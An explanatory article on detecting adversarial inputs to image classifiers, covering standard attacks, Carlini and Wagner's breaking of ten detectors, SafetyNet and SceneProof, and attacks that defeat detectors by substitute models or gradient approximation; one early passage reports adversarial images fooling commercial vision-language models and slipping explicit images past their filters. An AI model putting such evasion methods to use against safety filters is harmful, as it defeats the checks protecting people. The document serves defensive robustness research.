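# Detecting adversarial inputs by consistency checks and by how features change under noise

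## Adversarial inputs and how detectors of them are judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Many authors call this an "adversarial example". Most of the research concerns images, where the altered picture usually looks to a person just like the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first pointed out the effect in image classifiers, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard illustration. The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, about as strong as the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can hold, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

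Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small changes. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker can raise it by εmn by changing every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 can raise the score by about a thousand times m. Random noise of the same strength raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so its effects cancel on average and the label usually stays the same. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but they behave linearly enough that attacks built on this reasoning work.

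Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures with text. They then gave the images to commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, although the researchers had no access to these models' weights. In hundreds of attempts to pass one person off as another or to get explicit images past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

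### Features, logits and budgets

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The numbers in the inner layers are the network's features. From the last such list, φ(x) for an image x, the final layer computes one score per class, the logit. In the notation of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, the logit of class y is

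$$f_y(x) = \langle w_y, \phi(x) \rangle,$$

that is, the sum of the features after multiplying each by a weight that the network has learned for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The log-odds of another class z against the predicted class y are the difference

$$f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x).$$

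If the logit for "dog" is 9 and the logit for "cat" is 6, the log-odds of cat against dog are −3, and softmax makes cat about a twentieth as probable as dog. Another class's log-odds against the predicted class are strongly negative when the prediction is clear and near zero when the two almost tie. To change the label, an attacker has to push the log-odds of at least one other class above zero.

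The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three usual measures of this change. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

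An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Roth and colleagues used this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, because it was the smallest at which almost every attack succeeded. Attacks within it reduced one strong classifier's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. On ImageNet, whose pictures are larger, a budget of 2/255 was enough.

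### Four standard attacks

Almost every result on detection names one of four attacks. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, and moves every pixel by the whole budget ε in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),$$

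where J is the cost that training tries to keep low and y is the true class. It is cheap and crude.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the idea in many small steps. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and, after each step, cuts any pixel change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

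DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label. If a classifier's decision boundary (the surface where two classes tie) were flat, the shortest way across would be a straight line at right angles to it, and a formula would give its length. Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, moves the input by the distance the formula gives, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool change was about 0.2% of the size of the image, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

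The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change, by minimising two quantities together. In the form that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, turned against detectors, the attacker picks a target class t and solves

$$\text{minimise } \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where Z stands for the logits and a search finds a suitable constant c. The bracket shrinks as the target's logit overtakes its nearest rival. With κ at zero the attacker gains nothing from going further once the target is ahead, and a larger κ asks for a more confident mistake.

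These aims produce different kinds of adversarial input. PGD keeps increasing the error until its steps run out, often long after the label has flipped, so it tends to produce very confident mistakes. DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner at low κ, stop close to the decision boundary, where a little random noise often changes the label again. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that both traits are unusual in clean images, which makes the attacks easy to detect, and pointed out that an attacker can aim for the normal range in between. A detector that catches PGD and Carlini-Wagner inputs may therefore be detecting traits specific to those two attacks, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would do against a third.

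### From correct classification to detection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly. Goodfellow and his co-authors added adversarial inputs to the training data, which reduced the error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. When the retrained network still misclassified an adversarial input, its average confidence was 81.4%. Another early defence, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the softened outputs of the first. It seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time.

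Training on adversarial inputs is still widely used, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures this loss by comparing ordinary networks with hardened classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that includes 98 such classifiers for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of research into adversarial attacks, calls progress slow even on small perturbations and partly blames lax evaluation.

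By 2017 no proposed defence could classify adversarial inputs correctly, which Carlini and Wagner give as the reason researchers turned to detection. Detection appears easier because a detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with an image, not identify what the image really shows. The system can then reject the image or pass it to a person.

Two premises have guided much of the work on detecting adversarial inputs. One is that an adversarial input breaks an agreement that holds for clean inputs, for example between a street scene and its depth map, or between a picture and the text that a model gives for it. A detector built on this premise is a consistency check. The other is that adversarial inputs respond to noise in a characteristic way. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, for example, is based on the idea that noise moves the features of adversarial inputs, but not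 those of clean inputs, in a characteristic direction. SafetyNet, a detector from 2017, also uses signs inside the network, but it examines activation patterns and adds no noise.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and rare attacks

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those beyond a threshold. Loosening the threshold can raise the detection rate but also produces more false positives, so neither rate means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner recommended that every paper report at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

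When attacks are rare, even a false positive rate of 1% can be far too high. Suppose that 100 inputs in a million are adversarial and that a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the 100 adversarial inputs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop to about one in ten thousand.

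How much a false alarm matters depends on the response it triggers. Asking a user to take another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but stopping a car is more serious. The detection rate can also overstate how much protection a detector gives, because an attacker may try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of evading detection, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers of commercial models can probably test their images privately first, through a paid interface or their own account.

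### Attackers who know the detector

A defence-unaware attacker tries to fool the model without knowing that a detector is in place. A defence-aware attacker knows the detector and tries to fool both. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker in between, who knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the finished detector or its exact training data.

Security researchers judge detectors by how well they withstand defence-aware attackers, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Keeping a detector secret doesn't help much, since an attacker can train a copy on similar data and make images that fool the copy and may also fool the original. Carlini and Wagner tried this on one detector, giving the attacker and the defender half of the training data each. The attacker's images fooled the defender's system 98% of the time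 and needed only 4% more distortion than images made the same way to fool an unprotected network.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), attacks designed for specific defences have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading conferences. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers that included a test against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They still broke thirteen recent defences, most of which had been tested this way, but too weakly. *GraphRectify* (2026), which concerns moving detectors from one network to another, repeats that a detector must be tested against attacks that take it into account.

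### Ten detectors in 2017

This standard took hold for detectors because of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study. They tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and also CIFAR-10 where the method allowed. They first used their own attack, aimed only at the classifier, and then built a special attack for each detector that had not already failed. In the table of results, "distortion" is the average L2 distance between the original and the altered image. Fooling an unprotected MNIST network required a distortion of 2.05.

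| What the detector used | Defence-unaware attacker | Defence-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% detected on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% detected at 40% false positives | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | 98% detected on MNIST; on CIFAR-10 as above | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | 81% detected at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
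| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier limited to a few principal components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage: 62% detected at 37% false positives on MNIST | Already failed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | No difference found, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Already failed |
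| Density of features in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; distortion 3.81 |
| Disagreement when units switch off at random (dropout) | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; MNIST distortion 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | Removes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

The detector that uses inner layers caught 99% of inputs from weaker attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. At a false-positive rate of 28%, it would raise about 280,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million inputs.

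In two of the failures, a supposed mark of adversarial inputs turned out to be something else. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the data to those that vary least. On MNIST, adversarial digits used the last patterns much more than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the images. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels of clean images are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. An attacker can avoid changing the border, and on CIFAR-10 the difference did not appear at all. The density detector assumed that adversarial inputs land in regions of feature space where training images are sparse, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image had a higher density score than the clean one 80% of the time.

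Their attacks on the detectors were often simple. To attack the separate detector networks, they combined the classifier and detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which scores highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. They then ran the usual attack towards one of the ten real classes. To attack the density detector, they added a penalty term to the quantity the attack minimises. This term falls to zero once the altered image scores as well as a typical training image.

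The dropout detector was harder to defeat. It runs the network many times, switching off a random set of units each time, and flags an input if the answers vary too much. It still detected 60% of the attacks that used the eleventh-class trick, and an evaluator who stopped there might have reported a working defence. The trick fell short because the combined function varied over several orders of magnitude, which made it hard to optimise. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed a number of random versions of the network and searched for one image that all of them would assign to the target class. This worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it took about five times the usual distortion, which was still too little for a person to notice.

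They concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial inputs from ordinary images, and that the properties earlier papers had relied on were specific to particular attacks or data sets. Their evidence covers ten methods and two collections of small images, so it cannot rule out such a property. They considered randomness the most promising direction, since dropout was the only method they did not consider completely broken.

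## How SafetyNet spots unusual activation patterns

Most of the attacks that defeated the ten detectors of 2017 relied on gradients. The gradient of a score shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower that score. An attacker who can compute gradients for both the detector and the classifier can fool both in a single search. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) proposed a detector meant to leave the attacker no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's study of the ten detectors did not cover it.

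### From activations to codes

SafetyNet keeps the existing classifier and attaches a detector to one of its late layers, which consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial inputs produce patterns in the late ReLUs that natural images do not. The network has learned to turn familiar patterns into class scores, so its scores for unfamiliar patterns are unreliable.

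SafetyNet compares each ReLU output with one or more thresholds and records only which thresholds the output exceeds. Suppose four units output 0, 0.4, 2.3 and 1.1. A single threshold at 1 turns these outputs into the binary code 0011. Three thresholds, at 0.5, 1 and 2, turn them into the four-level code 0032. The resulting code is the image's activation pattern, and the detector receives only this code, not the exact outputs.

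### Comparing a code with stored ones

The detector itself is a support vector machine, a type of classifier that compares each new input with examples kept from its training. Lu and colleagues train it on the codes of clean and adversarial images. For a new code c it computes

$$f(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|c - c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b.$$

Here c₁ to c_N are the stored codes, and yᵢ is +1 if cᵢ came from a clean image and −1 if it came from an adversarial one. The weights αᵢ and the constant b come from training. The sign of f(c) decides whether the detector accepts the image. The exponential term is a radial basis kernel, which measures how similar two codes are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

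For binary codes the squared distance is simply the number of places h in which two codes differ, so the kernel is exp(−h/2σ²). Two choices of σ give very different results:

| Places that differ (h) | Narrow kernel (σ = 0.5) | Wide kernel (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.29 |

Suppose an attacker's image has a code that differs from the nearest acceptable one in ten places. With the wide kernel, correcting one place raises the similarity from 0.29 to 0.32, a large enough improvement to guide a search. With the narrow kernel, the same correction raises it from about 2 billionths to 15 billionths. The score f(c) hardly changes, so the attacker can't tell which changes help until the code is almost right.

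The thresholds are a separate obstacle because the gradient through them is zero almost everywhere, however wide the kernel is. For example, if a unit's output rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the code and the detector's score don't change.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied the effect of kernel width alone, without thresholds. They trained two support vector machines on the same two-dimensional data, one with a kernel ten times narrower than the other. Both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent from two starting points reached the decision boundary of the wide-kernel model, but with the narrow kernel the same points either moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps. On handwritten digits and spam e-mails, a small increase in kernel width sharply raised the attack's success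 rate. Another search method they tried, which follows the ratio of two class scores, worked better than gradient descent when there were more than two classes. That method doesn't apply to a detector with only two classes, like SafetyNet's, but the result shows that a model can resist one search method and still be vulnerable to another.

A defender cannot make the kernel arbitrarily narrow. When a code is far from all the stored ones, every exponential term is close to zero and f(c) is close to b. If b means "adversarial", the detector rejects every clean image with such a code. If b means "clean", it accepts the adversarial codes it is supposed to catch. To avoid both errors, the defender has to make σ large enough that the codes of new clean images count as similar to stored ones, which restores some of the gradient that an attacker can use.

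### Attacks that the detector had not seen

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet using a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG19 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They compared it with the "detection subnetwork", one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated, which reads the continuous outputs of an inner layer.

SafetyNet and the subnetwork detector did about equally well when trained and tested on the same attack. When they were trained on an iterative L∞ attack similar to PGD and tested on others, SafetyNet lost less accuracy than the subnetwork on CIFAR-10. It also lost relatively little on ImageNet, though there were no subnetwork results for comparison. Lu and colleagues think SafetyNet generalizes better because its thresholds remove small differences between attacks that a detector might otherwise overfit to. Generalizing to new attacks is an advantage because a defender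 rarely knows which attack to expect.

DeepFool was the hardest attack for SafetyNet to detect, especially on ImageNet. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and with ImageNet's thousand classes, a wrong one is often close by, so the attack can succeed without producing a very unusual activation pattern. When Lu and colleagues required DeepFool to move the image to a class outside the original five most probable, the attack became much weaker.

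*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018), which describes a detector that needs less computation, gives figures for SafetyNet on a small MNIST network. Trained on DeepFool inputs, SafetyNet detected 82% of DeepFool inputs and 92% of fast gradient sign inputs when it read one layer, and 92% and 98% when it read three. The fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by up to 80% of the brightness range, so its images must have been easy to recognise as altered. SafetyNet added between 23 and 36 times as much computation as the small network itself needed.

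### Rejecting unsure predictions

The trouble with DeepFool fits a more general pattern that Lu and colleagues found. Adversarial inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence tend to have more abnormal codes, which the detector catches. Inputs that only just change the label have more normal codes, but the classifier labels them with low confidence. SafetyNet therefore also rejects an image when the classifier's confidence is split between two classes.

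The test divides the second-highest class probability by the highest. If the classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 15%, the ratio is 0.25. Lu and colleagues rejected CIFAR-10 images with a ratio above 0.25 and ImageNet images with a ratio above 0.5. This is equivalent to rejecting an image when its two highest logits differ by less than 1.39 on CIFAR-10 or 0.69 on ImageNet.

To pass both tests, an attacker has to find an image that the classifier confidently misclassifies and whose code still looks normal. However, some clean images are also ambiguous, so the confidence test rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of clean ImageNet images, in addition to any that the support vector machine flagged.

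### Results against defence-aware attackers

Lu and colleagues then adapted several attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector. They measured the share of attempts in which the image was misclassified and went undetected, so lower numbers are better for the defender. "DeepFool, top 5" is the version that must move the image out of the five most probable classes.

| Data and attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with confidence test | Subnetwork | Subnetwork with confidence test |
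|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 96.2% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet, L0 | 25.2% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 26.4% | 15.1% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 13.0% | 8.3% | 21.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.5% |
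| ImageNet, DeepFool, top 5 | 30.1% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 22.0% |

On ImageNet, SafetyNet did better than the subnetwork against every attack. On CIFAR-10, the subnetwork did better against the L2 and fast gradient sign attacks when neither detector had the confidence test. With that test, SafetyNet did better against L2 but still not against fast gradient sign. SafetyNet's clearest advantage was against DeepFool, which almost always evaded the subnetwork without the confidence test.

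The CIFAR-10 percentages overstate both detectors' performance because they include attempts that never fooled the classifier. About 70% of the L2 attempts against SafetyNet left the image correctly classified. Among attacks that did change the label, the support vector machine missed 63% for L2, 50% for L0, 28% for fast gradient sign and 23% for DeepFool. Adding the confidence test reduced the miss rates to 25% for both L2 and L0, 14% for fast gradient sign and 9% for DeepFool.

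So many failed attempts suggest the attacks were weak. An L2 attack on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier nearly always succeeds, and Carlini and Wagner showed that a well-designed one also defeats the subnetwork with only a modest increase in distortion. Lu and colleagues' L2 attack got past the same type of subnetwork in only 12.3% of attempts. If it missed most of the adversarial inputs that get past the subnetwork, its 18.7% success rate against SafetyNet probably underestimates how often SafetyNet can be fooled.

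### The theory of p-domains

Lu and colleagues also offer a theory of why adversarial inputs exist and why SafetyNet should be hard to evade. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of cells. Within a cell, the same units are on, and the output is a linear function of the pixels. At the boundary between two cells, some unit switches on or off.

The number of cells probably grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nearly all cells contain no training image. Training mildly favors small weights, but no data forces a unit's output to stay low in an empty cell, so the output there can end up large if training overshoots. Lu and colleagues call a group of cells a "p-domain" if it contains few or no training examples, natural images almost never fall into it, and some unit's output is large inside it but small outside.

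They show that a network can represent such a region by combining three ReLUs into a narrow bump:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[R(x - s + \epsilon) - 2R(x - s) + R(x - s - \epsilon)\right],$$

where R is the ReLU function, x is the value of one pixel, s is the centre of the bump and ε is half its width. With s = 0 and ε = 1, the bump is 1 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 0.5, and 0 from x = 1 onwards. One more ReLU can combine bumps for several pixels into a single bump that is non-zero only where all of those pixels are close to particular values.

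This would explain how a network can do well on test images and still be easy to fool. Test images almost never fall into a p-domain, but an attacker can search for one near a given image and use the large outputs inside it to change the label. Reaching it means crossing many cell boundaries, which switches many units on or off and produces the odd patterns that SafetyNet looks for.

Lu and colleagues further argue that evasion is hard even if the attacker stops using the detector's gradient and instead looks for an adversarial image with the same code as an accepted clean image. Each unit's output must then be on the same side of its threshold as it is for the clean image. The set of images that meet such a condition can consist of separate pieces. In their example, a unit is the sum of one bump at x = 0 and another at x = 1, and for narrow bumps its output exceeds the threshold only near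 those two points. Such a set is not convex, and they conclude that the optimisation problem is intractable.

The theory does not show that SafetyNet is hard to evade in principle. Non-convex problems can be hard in the worst case, but many are easy in practice, including training a neural network and finding an ordinary adversarial input. The two-bump example is trivial to solve, because x = 0 and x = 1 both work and the attacker needs only one. The attacker also doesn't have to reproduce a particular code exactly, because the support vector machine must accept a range of codes to let new clean images through. The construction shows that a ReLU network could contain p-domains, but Lu and colleagues did not measure whether their trained networks do. They present the theory as one possible explanation, and it is a reasonable one.

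There is also practical evidence that attackers can match a network's internal features. In feature matching, the attacker picks a clean image of another class and changes the input until its features at an inner layer resemble that image's. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors but did not try it on SafetyNet. If the continuous outputs match closely, most of SafetyNet's thresholded code will match as well, and the attacker never needs the detector's gradient. With a narrow kernel, however, even a few mismatches in the code might be enough for detection.

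### Why hidden gradients are not robustness

SafetyNet's design depends on taking away the gradient, and the main objection is that this makes adversarial inputs harder to find by one method but does not remove them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, under the conditions set in the defences' own papers. SafetyNet was not among the nine, but Lu and colleagues describe its design as a form of "gradient obfuscation".

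Lu and colleagues anticipated this objection and tried attacking SafetyNet using a smoothed copy of it. They replaced each sharp threshold with a gradual S-shaped curve and widened the kernel, so that the search for an adversarial image had a gradient to follow. The attacks still tended to fail. They argue that a smoother copy is easier to search but less like the real detector, so an image that fools the copy may not fool the original. Their figures come from SceneProof, a system based on SafetyNet that checks a photograph against its depth map. SceneProof accepted 16.3% of fake scenes as real under the smoothed attack, compared with 9.7% with no attack and 32.8% with no detector.

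Athalye and colleagues got around this dilemma with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs each image through the real defence, with its sharp thresholds, so the attacker always knows the true score. The attacker substitutes a smooth function for the part that has no useful slope only when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps. Using the smooth function for both the score and the gradient failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Lu and colleagues describe smoothing the objective function, which suggests that they used this weaker attack.

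One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, resembles SafetyNet's code. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Its inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by treating each threshold as a ramp when computing the gradient. SafetyNet places its thresholds in a late layer and adds a kernel, so an attacker would have to adapt this method, for example by also widening the kernel when computing the gradient.

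Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. One is that an attack made without access to the defended network works better than an attack with full access, which should never happen if the full-access attack is effective. This happened in the SceneProof results when the goal was to pass off genuine scenes as fake. Attack images made on a separate ResNet succeeded without raising an alarm for 27.2% of scenes, compared with 3.7% for the full-access attack. For passing off fake scenes as real, which mattered more to Lu and colleagues, the full-access attack worked better, with a success rate of 16.3% compared with 1.3% for the ResNet images.

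*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) later turned these lessons into six automatic tests for whether an attack failed because of a flaw in the attack rather than because the model is robust. One test detects gradients of zero, and the recommended remedy is the approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced. Another detects when an image fools the attacker's stand-in model but not the real one, which is how Lu and colleagues explain the failure of their smoothed attack. By these standards, someone would need to try a better attack before that failure counts as evidence of robustness.

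### The failure of k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) argued in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* that their network was too irregular to attack through a smooth substitute. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which abruptly changes the next layer's input and can alter which outputs later layers keep. They proved that if the layers are wide enough, even small changes to the input will very probably have this effect on which outputs are kept. They knew of no smooth approximation, and argued that if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

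Tramèr and colleagues tested this design on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a normally trained network and 50.0% for one trained on adversarial inputs. An ordinary PGD attack worked poorly, even with 400 steps, because the loss jumped up and down between small plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, without using a smooth approximation. The averaging largely cancelled out the jumps and left a general slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the one trained on adversarial inputs.

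An attacker can also use averaging against thresholds, by averaging scores instead of gradients. For example, if the unit with a threshold of 1 outputs 0.5 instead of 0.4, the code stays the same. But if the attacker adds noise that shifts the output with a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit crosses the threshold in about 12% of trials when it starts from 0.4 and in about 16% when it starts from 0.5. Over many trials, the attacker can use this difference to choose a search direction. A very narrow kernel could still prevent this if all the noisy copies land so far from the stored codes that their scores are practically the same. The failure of k-Winners-Take-All therefore does not prove that SafetyNet would fail in the same way, but it does rule out the general argument that a discontinuous design is safe from attackers who search step by step.

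### A direct attack on SafetyNet

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked SafetyNet itself and got adversarial inputs past it in 98 of 100 attempts on MNIST. Lu and colleagues had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the system. They attached the detector to a layer of 2,048 units, divided the outputs into four levels, and trained the support vector machine on clean images and Carlini-Wagner inputs. They kept the confidence test with its limit of 0.25. Their classifier was 99.15% accurate on test images, and the detector was 95.15% accurate.

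Their attacker can submit images and see the logits and the detector's output, but does not know the weights, the layer that the detector reads or how the detector works. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker adds different amounts of random noise to the images and records how the classifier and the detector respond.
2. The attacker trains ordinary, smooth networks to imitate those responses. The copy of the detector works directly from pixels.
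3. The attacker runs a Carlini-Wagner-style search on the copies and checks each candidate against the real system, until one fools the classifier, passes the detector and has a low enough confidence ratio.

The noise in the first step shows how the responses change around each image, which is similar to the purpose of the averaging used against k-Winners-Take-All. The thresholds and the kernel don't block the attack because the attacker never computes a gradient through them.

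SafetyNet did force the attack to make larger changes. The average L2 distortion was 3.37, compared with 1.57 when Hashemi and colleagues used the same method on an undefended MNIST network. SafetyNet also withstood two weaker attacks that don't use the logits or the detector's output to guide the search. One trained its copy only on the classifier's labels and never succeeded, even when allowed changes of up to half the brightness range. The other used several separately trained networks and succeeded at most 17% of the time, with much larger distortions. Testing only those two attacks would have made SafetyNet look robust.

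The 98% applies to a reconstruction, and Hashemi and colleagues had to choose the thresholds themselves because Lu and colleagues do not explain how to set them. A better-tuned version might resist attacks better. MNIST is also the simplest of the usual data sets, but that is little reason to expect SafetyNet to do better on harder ones, since several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. There appears to be no published re-evaluation of SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the only figures for those versions are the ones Lu and colleagues obtained with their own attacks.

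## Checking an image against its depth map or another sensor

Lu and colleagues designed SafetyNet for an application they call SceneProof, which is meant to let people prove that a photograph shows a real scene without help from experts. Experts can look for mistakes in the vanishing points, shadows and direction of the light, but this is slow and hard to automate. With SceneProof, the photographer captures a depth map together with the picture, using a sensor that records the distance from the camera to the scene at every pixel. Cheap consumer sensors can do this. A neural network then classifies whether the picture and depth map belong to the same real scene, and SafetyNet's detector rejects inputs that produce suspicious activation patterns in that network.

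SceneProof checks whether two measurements of a scene, an image and a depth map, are consistent. It depends on depth maps being hard to fake. Anyone can edit a picture with ordinary software, but a forger would also have to produce a depth map that matches it. The depth sensor measures the scene separately from the camera, whereas a caption comes from the same pixels as the picture it describes.

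### Real scenes and fakes

The real scenes were living rooms and bedrooms from NYU Depth v2, a collection recorded with Microsoft's Kinect sensor. Lu and colleagues used 141,780 real pairs of picture and depth map for training and 57,542 for testing, and added an equal number of fakes to each set. Some fakes paired a picture with the wrong depth map. Others had a rectangle pasted in from elsewhere, or a depth map that no longer lined up with the picture. In the largest group, a network had estimated the depth from the picture alone.

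They kept five more kinds of fake out of the training data, to see how SceneProof would cope with the unfamiliar:

- pairs with every depth value set to zero
- pairs shrunk and then enlarged again, which removes fine detail
- pairs saved as low-quality JPEG files
- frames from the animated film *Sintel*, with depth from the film's 3D models
- pairs from Middlebury, a collection for testing stereo vision

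### How many fakes got through

The main results come from a random sample of 3,200 test pairs. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker started from a fake and altered only its depth map. The "subnetwork" is the older detector that Lu and colleagues used for comparison throughout.

| System | Fakes accepted, no attack | Fakes accepted, defence-aware attack | Real scenes turned away, no attack |
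|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no detector | 16.3% | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| With subnetwork | 8.4% | 26.3% | 10.2% |
| With SafetyNet on one layer | 9.7% | 16.3% | 9.4% |
| With SafetyNet on three layers | 8.4% | 13.2% | 9.9% |

Without an attack, SafetyNet on one layer rejected 66 more fakes per thousand than the network alone, but also 88 more real scenes per thousand. If half of submitted photographs were fake, the share of fakes among the accepted ones would fall from about 14% to about 10%. Acceptance would therefore still be weak proof that a photograph is real, and Lu and colleagues say that in practice a person should make the final decision on suspicious cases.

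The absolute rates are also uncertain. On the full test set, the network alone accepted 8.2% of fakes, about half the rate in the sample. A random sample of this size should match the full set much more closely, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

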